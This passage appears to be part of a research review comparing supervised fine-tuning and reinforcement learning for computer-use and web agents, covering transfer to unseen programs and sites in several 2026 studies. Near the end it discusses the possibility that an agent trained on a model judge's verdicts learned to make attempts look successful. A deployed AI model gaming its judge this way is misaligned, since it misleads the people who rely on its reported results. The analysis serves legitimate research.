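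A model trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than one trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues attribute these gains to moving from an easy environment to a hard one. But the same order lowered the WebShop score by 10.7 points, so starting with the easier environment does not reliably help.

Finally, they compared training on all five environments in sequence with training on a random mixture of them. The final scores were similar, although ALFWorld and SearchQA showed more forgetting during the long sequences. Both approaches used all five environments for training, so the comparison shows that one model can learn them all but doesn't measure transfer to a sixth.

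### Comparisons that include SFT

Xi and colleagues did not train a model with SFT, so their study shows limits on how well reinforcement fine-tuning transfers, but not whether it transfers better than SFT.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, provides part of the missing comparison. It trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning in one text environment and tested it in others. One version first had SFT on data from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The other first had only 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop, to reach a usable score there. Neither had trained on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, before the main reinforcement learning stage.

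| Reinforcement on | Tested on | In the SFT data? | Without SFT | With SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 34.0% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 20.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 14.0% | 14.1% → 9.8% |

SFT protected against later forgetting in the environments it covered. In Sokoban, which it didn't cover, the model with SFT lost 4 to 5 points during reinforcement learning, while the one without SFT held steady. The Sokoban results are the relevant ones for new interfaces, and they are a reason to make SFT before reinforcement learning as broad as possible. But this evidence is weak, because Sokoban was the only uncovered environment and scores were low throughout.

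These results also look worse for reinforcement fine-tuning than Xi and colleagues' results. After WebShop training, ALFWorld performance fell by 15 points in this study without SFT, but by only 2.4 points in their 7B model. Whether reinforcement helps or harms performance in other environments seems to depend on the starting model as well as the environment.

Liu and colleagues reduced the damage by adding irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to the training observations. This raised the average score in other environments for all six combinations of starting model and training environment, with relative gains of 6% to 33% based on their published scores. Variety in the training input thus helped reinforcement fine-tuning, as it had helped SFT in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

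Two studies directly compare SFT and reinforcement fine-tuning on tool calling, where the model writes a call to a named function. This is similar to the work of an agent that can use commands as well as the mouse. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and with GRPO, using similar amounts of compute, then changed the tools. They renamed some tools, gave others meaningless names, and left some with familiar names but changed their descriptions to forbid using them.

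Both models got worse. The SFT model relied too much on the tool names it had learned, while the GRPO model made better use of the descriptions. But the GRPO model also tended to miss that a task was impossible, which Lv and colleagues attribute to its reward for reaching answers. An agent in an unfamiliar application needs to use descriptions well and to recognize when the feature it's looking for doesn't exist. Lv and colleagues propose adding altered tool names and unexpected tool responses to the SFT data to make the SFT model more robust.

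Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three tool-calling datasets and a mixture of them. SFT was the best method on familiar data in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO was the best in 29 of 54 transfer comparisons, with an average lead over SFT of less than a point.

A third of those 54 comparisons don't test transfer, however, because they use models trained on the mixture, which includes examples from every test dataset. In the other 36, GRPO was the best method 25 times and led SFT by an average of 1.4 points. Some individual differences were much larger, in both directions. After training on Glaive, a dataset with no parallel calls, the 1.7B model scored 43.5% with SFT and 72.8% with GRPO on xLAM, where more than half the examples need several calls at once. After training on ToolACE, the 4B model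 scored 75.5% on xLAM with SFT and 41.4% with GRPO, far below the 76.6% it had scored before training.

GRPO had a small lead on transfer in this study, but it used substantially more compute per example. The models were scored on whether their calls matched a reference answer, much like the single-action tests on screenshots, so they never had to recover from their own mistakes.

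## Reward training on some desktop programs, testing on others

Xi and colleagues found that text agents that practised in one environment improved only a little in others. Du, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *ComputerSD* with agents that work from screenshots. They trained two models by live reinforcement learning on some of OSWorld-Verified's task categories, then tested them on the remaining categories and on Windows.

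### Leaving out Chrome and multi-program tasks

The training set had 222 tasks in eight categories, covering the LibreOffice programs, an image editor, a mail program, a media player, a code editor and the Linux system. The 139 held-out tasks use the Chrome browser or need several programs. The evaluation also included WindowsAgentArena's 154 tasks, with no training on Windows.

One model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, is a general vision-language model. The other, EvoCUA-8B, had already been through training for computer use. In each of 180 updates, the model attempted four tasks eight times each, which works out at about 26 attempts per training task. One copy of each model trained with GRPO on final outcomes alone, and another also got feedback on every step. The scores average three test runs:

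| Model and training | Training tasks | Chrome and multi-program tasks | Windows tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, before training | 40.5% | 23.0% | 19.2% |
| GRPO on outcomes | 48.2% | 21.6% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with step feedback | 47.5% | 27.5% | 24.5% |
| EvoCUA-8B, before training | 47.3% | 31.6% | 24.4% |
| GRPO on outcomes | 52.2% | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| GRPO with step feedback | 55.7% | 35.4% | 27.8% |

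At face value, outcome-only GRPO made both agents better at the tasks they trained on and slightly worse at the held-out ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect if RL generalizes.

The drop is only 1.4 points for each model, though, or about two tasks out of 139. Even with three test runs averaged, the difference between two such scores could have a standard error of up to 3 points from chance in testing alone, and variation between training runs would add to that. It's safer to conclude that outcome-only GRPO didn't help on the held-out tasks than that it did harm.

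It's also unclear why GRPO didn't help on the other programs. The 222 tasks in the first column are the training tasks, so the experiment has no score for new tasks in familiar programs. GRPO may have taught the models those particular tasks and little else. If so, they would have done no better on a new spreadsheet task than on a Chrome task. Holding out 50 of the 222 tasks from training would have shown whether the models struggled with new software or with new tasks in general.

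Most of the held-out tasks mainly test longer workflows rather than unfamiliar programs. Going by the task counts in *CUA-Lite*, at least 93 of the 139 are multi-program tasks, which often combine programs from the training set. Chrome is a new category of program, but Du and colleagues don't report its score separately.

Qwen gained 4.1 points, about six tasks, on Windows, a platform it hadn't trained on, while EvoCUA's score didn't change. Qwen's gain may come from what it learned about programs that appear in both benchmarks.

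Nobody fine-tuned either model on demonstrations of the same 222 tasks. This is the biggest gap for comparing methods, because SFT might have done better or much worse on Chrome.

### Feedback on every step

An outcome reward gives the whole attempt one score. In an example from the paper, an agent has to make LibreOffice save automatically every three minutes. It opens the right settings page but never ticks the checkbox that enables the setting. It types 3 into a greyed-out field, clicks OK and declares success. If other attempts in the group succeeded, GRPO makes every action in this one less likely, including the correct clicks that led to the settings page.

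Du and colleagues add a second signal to GRPO, using a method called on-policy self-distillation:

1. After each action, a separate model, the analyzer, compares the screenshots from before and after. It scores the step and writes short advice on what the agent should have done and avoided.
2. The agent's own model reads the response it had already written, this time with the advice in its prompt, and recomputes the probability of each token.
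3. A token that becomes more likely with the advice is probably worth reinforcing, and one that becomes less likely is probably worth discouraging.

Written out, the shift for token $l$ of response $y$ is

$$\delta_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid h, g, y_{<l}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid h, y_{<l})$$

where $h$ is the ordinary context and $g$ is the advice. These shifts turned out to be unreliable. More than 80% of the tokens in correct steps became less likely once the model saw the advice. The team therefore weights each shift by a gate,

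$$\gamma_l = \sigma(5\, s\, \delta_l)$$

where $s$ is the analyzer's score for the step and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the score is +1 for a useful step and −1 for a useless one, and the advice makes a token 1.65 times as likely, so that $\delta_l$ is 0.5. The gate is then 0.92 if the analyzer approved the step and 0.08 if it didn't. A shift that contradicts the analyzer's verdict therefore counts for very little.

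The training loss combines the ordinary GRPO term with the new signal, which has a weight of only 0.01. During testing, the agent works without the analyzer.

### Where the held-out gain came from

With step feedback, both models scored higher on the held-out tasks than they had before training, by 4.5 and 3.8 points. They finished 5.9 and 5.2 points ahead of outcome-only GRPO, or about eight and seven tasks. Qwen's whole advantage came from the held-out tasks, since it scored slightly lower on the training tasks than with outcome-only GRPO. These leads are at most about twice the testing error, so they aren't conclusive, but they appear in both models and also on Windows, though more weakly there for Qwen.

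The team then removed or changed parts of the method, using Qwen and all 361 OSWorld tasks:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8% |
| GRPO on outcomes | 37.9% |
| GRPO on outcomes plus the sum of the step scores | 37.4% |
| Full method | 39.8% |
| Analyzer without its own fine-tuning | 38.0% |
| Advice written before the attempt | 35.0% |
| No gate | 36.6% |
| Feedback weight of 0.1 | 35.6% |
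| Feedback weight of 0.001 | 37.1% |

Badly matched feedback seems to be worse than none. Advice written in advance assumes one route through the task, so it misleads an agent that takes another. Single-action rewards have the same problem, as in the Ctrl+S case.

These scores can't show which part of the method helps with new software, because 222 of the 361 tasks are training tasks. They're also noisy. With a feedback weight of 0.001, the method is almost identical to plain GRPO but scored 0.8 points lower, and the full method's lead is only 1.9 points.

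The row for the untuned analyzer matters most for comparing SFT with reinforcement. The full method trains its analyzer by SFT on 34,188 steps that Kimi K3, a much stronger model from Moonshot AI, had scored and commented on. Without that training, the method scored 38.0%, practically the same as plain GRPO. The overall gain therefore seems to depend on Kimi K3's knowledge, passed on through the analyzer, which makes the full method a mixture of reinforcement and distillation. SFT on Kimi K3's own attempts would have been a fairer baseline than plain GRPO, which had no teacher.

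Kimi K3's comments covered only the training tasks, so they revealed nothing about the held-out ones. Its labels were sometimes wrong. In the published autosave example, it labeled the agent's final declaration of success an effective step, although the setting never changed.

Adding up the step scores without the advice didn't help, but this is a weak test of step rewards in general. The sum is still one number for the whole attempt, and a longer attempt can collect more points.

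A published example suggests that the agent may have learned to check its work. In a held-out Chrome task, both trained versions of the agent typed a new profile name. The version trained on outcomes stopped there and failed, while the other reopened the profile menu to check that the name had changed, and succeeded. Checking one's work is useful in any program, so this habit could plausibly help the agent in new ones, but the evidence is a single hand-picked case.

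Training with step feedback also reached plain GRPO's final score, using 56% as many attempts for Qwen and 22% as many for EvoCUA. But analysing each step reduced the number of attempts per hour to 57% of plain GRPO's, so it saved almost no time for Qwen.

### Step rewards and imitation on live websites

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, did include an imitation arm, though on websites instead of desktop programs. Over ten rounds, the agent attempted 256 tasks per round from a set based on WebVoyager. The team compared three ways of learning from the agent's own attempts:

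- Rejection fine-tuning imitated the successful attempts.
- Rule-based GRPO went back to screens from successful attempts, sampled new actions and rewarded those that matched the action the agent had originally taken.
- Judged GRPO also sampled new actions, but a second model looked at each one, marked on the screenshot, and decided whether it would advance the task.

The judge had to predict the effects of the new actions because none were carried out, whereas the analyzer in Du and colleagues' method has access to what happened.

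| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, before training | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| Rule-based GRPO | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| Judged GRPO | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |
| 8B model, before training | 25.6% | 20.8% | 12.2% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 31.8% | 23.6% | 26.9% |
| Rule-based GRPO | 33.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
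| Judged GRPO | 43.2% | 30.6% | 28.2% |

WebVoyager is closest to the training tasks. The other two benchmarks mostly use other sites, but the team didn't separate sites seen in training from new ones, so these benchmarks are only a rough test of unseen software.

Judged GRPO's lead over rejection fine-tuning shrinks as the test tasks become less like the training tasks. It is 11 to 13 points on WebVoyager, 7 to 8 on Mind2Web-Live and 1 to 5 on Online-Mind2Web. The Mind2Web-Live scores are all multiples of 1/72, so an 8-point lead is probably six tasks. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own successes, more than doubled the 8B model's score on Online-Mind2Web, so much of the agent's gain on less familiar sites didn't require a reward for individual steps.

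Some of the judge's advantage came from making screens from failed attempts usable for training. When He and colleagues restricted the 4B model to screens from successful attempts, rule-based rewards gave 34.7% on WebVoyager and two different judges gave 36.6% and 36.8%. The full method, which also used screens from failed attempts, reached 42.4%. The two baselines discarded these screens, on which the agent may already have gone wrong.

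The weaker of the two judges, an open 4B model with no special training, worked about as well as GPT-5-mini. But Du and colleagues' untuned analyzer brought almost no gain, and only 42% of its outputs had a valid format. The judge only had to give a yes-or-no verdict, which is much easier than the analyzer's task of writing useful advice.

### Practising on a hundred applications

Training on 222 tasks in a few programs is narrow, and outcome rewards may transfer better with more variety. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop programs and 94 websites that imitate products such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce.

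A practice task needs a starting state, an instruction and a verifier. When one AI agent writes all three, the verifier tends to check that agent's construction steps. Wang and colleagues instead have one agent build the starting state and a finished state, while another writes the verifier from the task description, without access to the first agent's scripts. They keep a task only if the verifier scores the starting state 0 and the finished state 1. The task must then pass a vote by several language models and a test in which a strong agent attempts it.

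The smaller of two Qwen3.5 models was first trained on successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reinforcement learning then used a close relative of GRPO with outcome rewards, on 10,858 tasks in more than 80 applications.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before and after | WebArena, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.5% → 62.1% | 40.8% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.2% → 72.6% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

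The OSWorld gains mostly show improvement on new tasks in familiar programs, since the training applications included LibreOffice and other standard desktop software. For the smaller model, the gains came from reinforcement. The warm start, which was SFT on a stronger model's successes, left it at about 53% on OSWorld, slightly below its original score. Reinforcement on tasks from the same collection then added about 9 points.

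WebArena is the better test of new interfaces because none of its sites were in the training set. But the mock applications used in training include imitations of GitLab, Reddit and online-shop dashboards, and WebArena has a copy of GitLab, a Reddit-like forum and a shop dashboard. Those three sites are roughly level 2 on the scale of novelty, a different application with the same function.

The WebArena gain was about half the OSWorld gain for the smaller model and a fifth for the larger one. If the team ran all 812 WebArena tasks, the gains amount to about 30 and 16 more tasks solved, each from a single training run. These gains are modest, but they suggest that the flat held-out scores under outcome-only GRPO in Du and colleagues' experiment may be partly due to narrow training rather than an unavoidable result of outcome rewards. The two experiments differ in model size, warm start and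 much else, so the comparison is only suggestive. Wang and colleagues also don't give a WebArena score for the model after SFT alone, so some of the transfer could have come from Claude's demonstrations.

### Whether more applications means more transfer

Wang and colleagues describe the variety of applications as a separate way to scale reinforcement fine-tuning, but they tested it with SFT, because repeating the reinforcement runs would have cost too much. A full run with the smaller model takes about 23,000 GPU-hours. They trained it on successful demonstrations from the mock websites and tested it on OSWorld:

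| Applications | Demonstrations per application | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 38 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 75 | 6,000 |

Going from 10 to 80 applications with the same total number of demonstrations improved results modestly, and doubling that total improved them considerably more. The team concludes that more data can't replace variety, but the experiment doesn't establish this because it has no run with 10 applications and 6,000 demonstrations. If anything, the amount of data mattered more than the variety of applications.

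It is still useful evidence about SFT. The demonstrations came from websites and the test used desktop programs, so the extra variety seems to have helped on software quite unlike the training set.

For reinforcement, the team varied only the number of tasks. Training on 12,000 tasks gave a higher OSWorld score than training on 3,000 or 1,400, but that score again mostly measures progress in familiar programs. The team did not measure how transfer from reinforcement grows with the number of practice applications. The closest result is from Xi and colleagues, who found that a second training environment added almost nothing for text agents.

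After reinforcement training, the agent also began to send several actions at once before looking at the screen again, which made attempts 33–45% shorter. These groups of actions usually consisted of typing some text and pressing a key, and the agent still sent about nine in ten left clicks alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the habit to the limit on steps. Acting without looking is efficient when the agent knows what will happen next, but riskier in a program it has never seen. They didn't test the habit in unfamiliar programs.

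### Reinforcement after SFT

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*, report scores after each stage of training. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and ran SFT on successful attempts by Kimi K2.5, 795 on the desktop and 1,496 in the browser. They then ran GRPO on 252 desktop tasks and 900 browser tasks.

| Stage | OSWorld-Verified | Online-Mind2Web | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.4% | 38.7% | 49.2% |
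| After SFT | 34.4% | 57.4% | 61.5% |
| After SFT and reinforcement | 37.7% | 63.0% | 72.3% |

Both training stages raised scores on every benchmark, and SFT raised them more each time. Reinforcement training added 3.3 points on OSWorld, or about 12 tasks. It added more on WebVoyager than on Online-Mind2Web, as in He and colleagues' results. Both teams drew practice tasks from collections based on WebVoyager. SFT added more on Online-Mind2Web (18.7 points) than on WebVoyager (12.3).

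That fits Vattikonda and colleagues' finding that gains from practice shrank more on new tasks than gains from SFT did. The fit is weak because the two web benchmarks use different judges. Yu and colleagues also removed browser tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks, but they didn't remove the benchmarks' websites. They had no control that continued SFT for as long.

They did run a clean test of one kind of new interface, the harness, using text agents on everyday tool tasks. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with SFT and reinforcement in one harness, ZeroClaw, and tested it in two others:

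| Harnesses in training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in ZeroClaw alone produced about a third of the gain in OpenClaw that training in all three did, and less than a quarter of the gain in Codex. Shi and colleagues found that a similarly small share of the gain remained when they left the test programs out of SFT. The ZeroClaw experiment didn't separate the two training stages, so we can't tell from the table which one transferred.

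Yu and colleagues also compared 100 of these text agents' attempts from before reinforcement with 100 from after it. After reinforcement, the agents more often read back their own changes to confirm them, as the Chrome agent did when it reopened the profile menu. They also recovered from errors better, but recovery remained their weakest ability, which is a little disappointing because live reinforcement should in theory help most there.

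Reinforcement learning after SFT can also add nothing. *CUA-Lite* ran GRPO on the 4B model it had fine-tuned on GPT-5.5's desktop attempts, using the official reinforcement split of the same task collection, and the held-out score didn't rise. The paper suggests that SFT may have already taught the model most of what those tasks could offer. If so, every attempt in most groups would have succeeded, which gives GRPO no signal.

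They switched to 814 synthetic LibreOffice tasks, and the score on OSWorld's LibreOffice tasks rose from 32.8% to 38.6%, averaged over five training runs. The repeated runs make this one of the more reliable gains from reinforcement in this area. But the new tasks were also closer to the test, because they came from templates that cover the operations in OSWorld's own tasks. Either difference could explain why the second attempt worked. The share of groups with mixed results on the first set of tasks would help show which one did, but the team doesn't report it. They also caution that the desktop gain doesn't show transfer to unseen applications, since the model was trained and tested on the same three LibreOffice programs.

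## One starting model, two sets of training websites

Reinforcement fine-tuning can do better or worse than SFT depending on the websites and tasks an agent practises on. Two experiments from 2026 show this unusually clearly because both started reinforcement fine-tuning from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same algorithm and harness. One agent practised on live websites and the other on offline copies. The agent that practised on live sites scored well above the SFT checkpoint on live benchmarks but below it on self-hosted ones.

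### The shared checkpoint and the live websites

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small vision-language model. A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family attempted thousands of web tasks, and the team selected 412 of its successes, on 70 websites, keeping only the shortest success for each task and limiting the number of tasks per site. Three passes of SFT on these trajectories produced the checkpoint, OpenWebRL-4B-SFT.

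The team then ran GRPO on about 2,200 live-website tasks, with five attempts per task. They limited each attempt to 15 steps at first and 30 steps later in training.

Live websites have no verifier scripts, so GPT-4.1 judged each attempt from the instruction, the final answer, the list of actions and three recent screenshots. In one published example, the agent had to find the five-star dentist closest to a given zip code. It named a dentist 0.2 miles away, but GPT-4.1 rejected the answer because the screenshots showed that the search had stayed in a different town.

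An attempt receives a reward of 1 if it follows the required format and the judge accepts it, −1 if it ends because of repeated format errors, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of five attempts succeed, two fail and one ends because of format errors. The advantages are then +1.07 for each success, −0.27 for each failure and −1.60 for the attempt with format errors, a penalty six times as large as that for a failure.

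*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly describes the same agent under another name, Orchard-GUI-4B. Both papers report the same base model, 412 trajectories and training recipe. Their scores on three benchmarks match to the decimal, both after SFT and after reinforcement, and several people worked on both papers. The two reports therefore count as one experiment.

### Offline copies of 123 websites

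*WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built working copies of 153 real websites, including Airbnb, YouTube and Carvana. Coding agents explored each site in a browser and rebuilt it with its own pages, images and database. Human reviewers then carried out every task on the copy and sent defects back for repair. The reviews mattered because 13 of the 26 copies in a pilot had visual errors and 14 had broken or shallow features.

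The copies allow tasks that are hard to practise on the live web. In a typical Online-Mind2Web task, the agent looks up the baggage allowance for economy class on Qatar Airways. In one WebHarbor task, the agent logs in to the Airbnb copy, compares the two cheapest cultural tours in New York, books the cheaper one for three guests and reports the confirmation code. About 65% of WebHarbor's 3,518 tasks are searches for information, 32% require a login and 36% involve a lasting change, such as a booking.

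The WebHarbor agent trained on 2,288 tasks from 123 of the copies. The team held out all 15 WebVoyager sites, 15 other sites and a fifth of the tasks on each remaining site. They reused GPT-4.1's verdict as the reward. Each task also has a verifier script, which can compare the site's database before and after an attempt to check that the agent made the requested changes and no others. The team logged the scripts' results during training but didn't use them as the reward.

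Besides their websites and tasks, the two runs differed in their step limits and number of training rounds. The WebHarbor agent could take up to 50 steps per attempt from the start and trained for 100 rounds, while the live-trained agent trained for 140.

### Ahead of SFT on live sites, behind it on self-hosted ones

| Test | Scored by | Starting model | After SFT | SFT, then live sites | SFT, then WebHarbor |
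|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Model | 52.6% | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Model | 32.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebArena | Script | 17.3% | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| WebArena, agent must log in | Script | 15.5% | 21.2% | 16.8% | 26.1% |
| WebHarbor test | Script | 19.7% | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |
| WebHarbor test | AI agent | 24.5% | 35.5% | 25.7% | 41.5% |

Reinforcement fine-tuning on live sites added 13.9 and 20.0 points to the SFT scores on the two live benchmarks. On the WebHarbor test, however, it lowered the score back to 19.7%, the same as before SFT. On WebArena, SFT had raised the number of solved tasks from 39 to 59 out of 226, and reinforcement fine-tuning on live sites lowered it to 46.

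The score on the WebHarbor test fell by about 29 of 306 tasks, which is nearly three standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. The score on WebArena fell by 13 tasks, which could be due to chance if considered alone. Both results come from a single training run.

The comparison between SFT and live practice is fair within each row, because one team measured both scores in the same way. Yang and colleagues ran the live benchmarks, and the WebHarbor team ran the self-hosted ones. The WebHarbor team had an interest in showing that live practice has limits, but it included five of the ten OpenWebRL authors, so it is less likely than a rival group to have configured the test badly.

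All these agents are small. In the same harness, GPT-6 Astra scores 86.7% on the WebHarbor test by script.

### Looking for the cause of the fall

The scoring method doesn't explain the gap. On the WebHarbor test, a second scorer, an AI agent that reviews the whole attempt and can inspect the site's database, also put the live-trained agent about 10 points below the SFT checkpoint. The second scorer matters because an agent trained on a model's verdicts could learn to write answers that pass a model's review but fail a script's check.

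Logging in doesn't explain the fall on WebArena either. The live-trained agent solved 13 fewer tasks than the SFT checkpoint on the usual version of the benchmark, which logs the agent in automatically, and 10 fewer when the agents had to log in themselves.

Offline copies as such don't seem to be the problem either. WebHarbor tested the starting model and Orchard's agent on the copies of WebVoyager's 15 sites, using a task set that started from WebVoyager's own tasks. The starting model scored 62.8% and Orchard's agent 78.5%. If Orchard's agent is the live-trained one, its practice carried over well to copied sites when the tasks resembled those it had practised. WebHarbor gives no score there for the SFT checkpoint, so this doesn't show that live practice beat SFT on the copies.

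That leaves the kind of task as the most likely cause. Online-Mind2Web marks all 300 of its tasks as needing no login, and only one of WebVoyager's 643 tasks explicitly tells the agent to sign in with credentials. The live-trained agent's practice tasks probably also focused mostly on public information, although Yang and colleagues don't break them down by type.

WebHarbor emphasizes tasks that require a login or change something. The live-trained agent trails WebHarbor's agent by 13.3 points on WebHarbor tasks that need a login, and by 21.4 points on WebArena transactions. But on WebHarbor tasks that change something, it trails by 10.8 points, only slightly more than its overall deficit of 10.3 points on that test. It must therefore be about 10 points behind on the other tasks too, so lack of practice at changing things can't fully explain the gap.

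The results for individual WebArena sites show the same pattern, though the counts are small. On the map site, where tasks are mostly questions about places and routes, the SFT checkpoint solved six tasks and the live-trained agent solved three. On the GitLab site, where many tasks involve changing a project, each solved 13.

Task length may matter more than whether a task changes anything on the site. Practice on live sites shortened the agent's average attempt on Online-Mind2Web from 14.0 steps to 8.9. Shorter attempts are efficient for short look-ups, but more than half of WebHarbor's tasks require information from several pages, and an agent that stops too early would fail at both searches and bookings. The 50-step limit in WebHarbor training left more room for long tasks.

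The live-trained agent also learned habits specific to the live web. The share of its steps that discussed CAPTCHAs, refused access or similar obstacles rose from 14.2% to 23.7%. Dealing with these obstacles is useful on real websites, where they accounted for 51 of 100 failures that Yang and colleagues inspected, but it has little value on a self-hosted site. Both explanations are conjectures. A good first step in testing them would be to compare how the two agents' failed WebArena attempts end.

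The live-trained agent practised on more websites than the WebHarbor agent but did worse on WebArena, whose sites were not among the WebHarbor agent's training copies. By the WebHarbor team's count, the live-trained agent had 2,102 tasks across 704 sites, or about three per site. The WebHarbor agent had about 19 tasks on each of 123 sites. Earlier experiments suggested that a wider range of applications helps transfer. This one suggests that many sites aren't enough if the agent does much the same thing on all of them.

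### How much practice on the copies added

The WebHarbor agent has the highest score in every row of the table, but its lead over SFT is small on the tests scored by scripts: 2.7 points (six tasks) on WebArena and 0.9 points (about three tasks) on the WebHarbor test. Either lead could easily be due to chance. SFT on 412 demonstrations had already added 8.8 and 9.4 points on those tests, far more than the better of the two reinforcement runs added afterwards.

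The lead grows to 4.9 points, or 11 tasks, when the agent has to log in to WebArena itself. WebHarbor also points out that its agent lost only 2.7 points without automatic login, compared with 4.9 for the SFT checkpoint. This is a weak argument, because the untrained starting model lost even less, 1.8 points, since it had fewer successes to lose. The agent's higher score is better evidence that it learned something about logging in.

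On the WebHarbor test, the lead over SFT is 6.0 points when the AI agent does the scoring. The AI agent and the scripts agree on only 87% of the WebHarbor agent's attempts, the lowest rate for any small model in the test. Training on GPT-4.1's verdicts may have taught the WebHarbor agent to produce attempts that look successful. The scripts may also reject valid solutions, a risk the team acknowledges. Repeating the training with the existing scripts as the reward would help separate these explanations.

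The WebHarbor agent's scores on live sites call for more caution. The WebHarbor team measured only its own agent and left out attempts that ran into obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. It copied the other agents' scores from the earlier paper. Those scores count all tasks and come from runs that used a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs.

The choice of protocol can affect scores a lot. Yang and colleagues also evaluated their agent under a second protocol, without the paid service, excluding blocked tasks and using a different judge. With 15-step practice alone, the agent scored 65.0% on Online-Mind2Web under the official protocol. For the second protocol, they report only that it scored over 50%. The WebHarbor agent leads the live-trained one by 3.4 points on that benchmark, a gap that a change of protocol could easily produce or hide.

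Its 7.1-point lead on WebVoyager is also uncertain, because modest changes to training can move scores on this benchmark by 5 to 7 points. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with a smaller judge trained to imitate it, their agent's WebVoyager score fell from 74.1% to 68.9%, though its average over three benchmarks hardly changed. In another run, they allowed 30 steps from the start instead of beginning with 15, and the WebVoyager score was 66.7%.

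A better estimate of the gain on live sites comes from tasks where the SFT checkpoint and both reinforcement-trained agents had valid attempts. Only 139 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks qualified, and 128 of those were searches for information. On these 128, the WebHarbor agent beat the SFT checkpoint by 15.1 points, which is smaller than the 23.4-point difference in the table but still substantial. This shows that practice on offline copies can help on real websites.

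It provides less evidence about new interfaces, because all 123 training copies are of sites in Online-Mind2Web. The team left the benchmark's own tasks out of training, but for most of the benchmark, the agent was doing new tasks on sites whose copies it had practised on, which is close to the easiest of the five levels of novelty.

WebHarbor's reinforcement stage did not use WebVoyager's sites, but some of them were probably in the SFT data that all three agents share. Peng and colleagues say they limited the share of demonstrations from sites such as Amazon and Coursera, which are both in WebVoyager.

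The WebHarbor test also consists mostly of tasks from familiar sites. It has 306 tasks, two from each of 153 sites, so 246 come from sites used in training and 60 from held-out sites. The team gives one overall score, although separate scores for the two groups would be the most direct measure of transfer in the study.

WebArena is therefore the best test of unfamiliar interfaces here. Its sites are different applications with familiar functions, and SFT did better on them than one reinforcement run and about as well as the other. Neither team gave the SFT checkpoint more demonstrations while its copies were trained with reinforcement. SFT on successful attempts at WebHarbor's booking and account tasks would show whether those tasks also help through imitation or only through reinforcement.

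### Reinforcement without the warm start

In the same project, Peng and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, skipping SFT. They report that both runs reached similar rewards on the training tasks, but on Online-Mind2Web the run that started from the SFT checkpoint passed 50%, while the run without SFT stayed below 40%.

SFT may have given the first agent a head start that the second never made up. Yang and colleagues describe a lead of about 10 points throughout training, so reinforcement seems to have improved both agents by similar amounts overall. But the two agents improved on different tasks. On the hardest third of the difficulty scale, reinforcement added 22.3 points after SFT and only 2.3 points without it. Without SFT, the agent probably failed every attempt at more of the hard tasks, which gave GRPO no signal to learn from on those tasks.

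When the team ran SFT on 1,900 less carefully selected trajectories instead of 412, the model was fairly strong at the start of reinforcement fine-tuning, but it stopped improving early and finished lower. They suggest that heavier imitation makes a model less able to change. The larger set also had a different mix of tasks, so its size may not be the reason for the lower result.

Peng and colleagues found something similar with agents that fix bugs in software projects. They compared reinforcement after SFT on 512 trajectories with reinforcement after SFT on 107,000. They tested both agents on SWE-bench Verified, which resembles the training tasks, and on a multilingual version that they treat as out-of-domain. After SFT on 512 trajectories, reinforcement added 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on the multilingual version. After SFT on 107,000, it added 3.2 points on SWE-bench Verified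 and slightly lowered the multilingual score.

Reinforcement improved transfer more after light SFT than after heavy SFT, but this doesn't mean developers should keep SFT light. On the unfamiliar tasks in the multilingual benchmark, the lightly trained agent reached 28.7% after reinforcement, while the agent trained on far more demonstrations reached 51.0% with SFT alone.

Yang and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on live sites, starting from the SFT checkpoint. Its score on new tasks fell steadily to below 30%, while GRPO's passed 50%. Rejection fine-tuning did much better in the studies by Vattikonda and colleagues and by He and colleagues.

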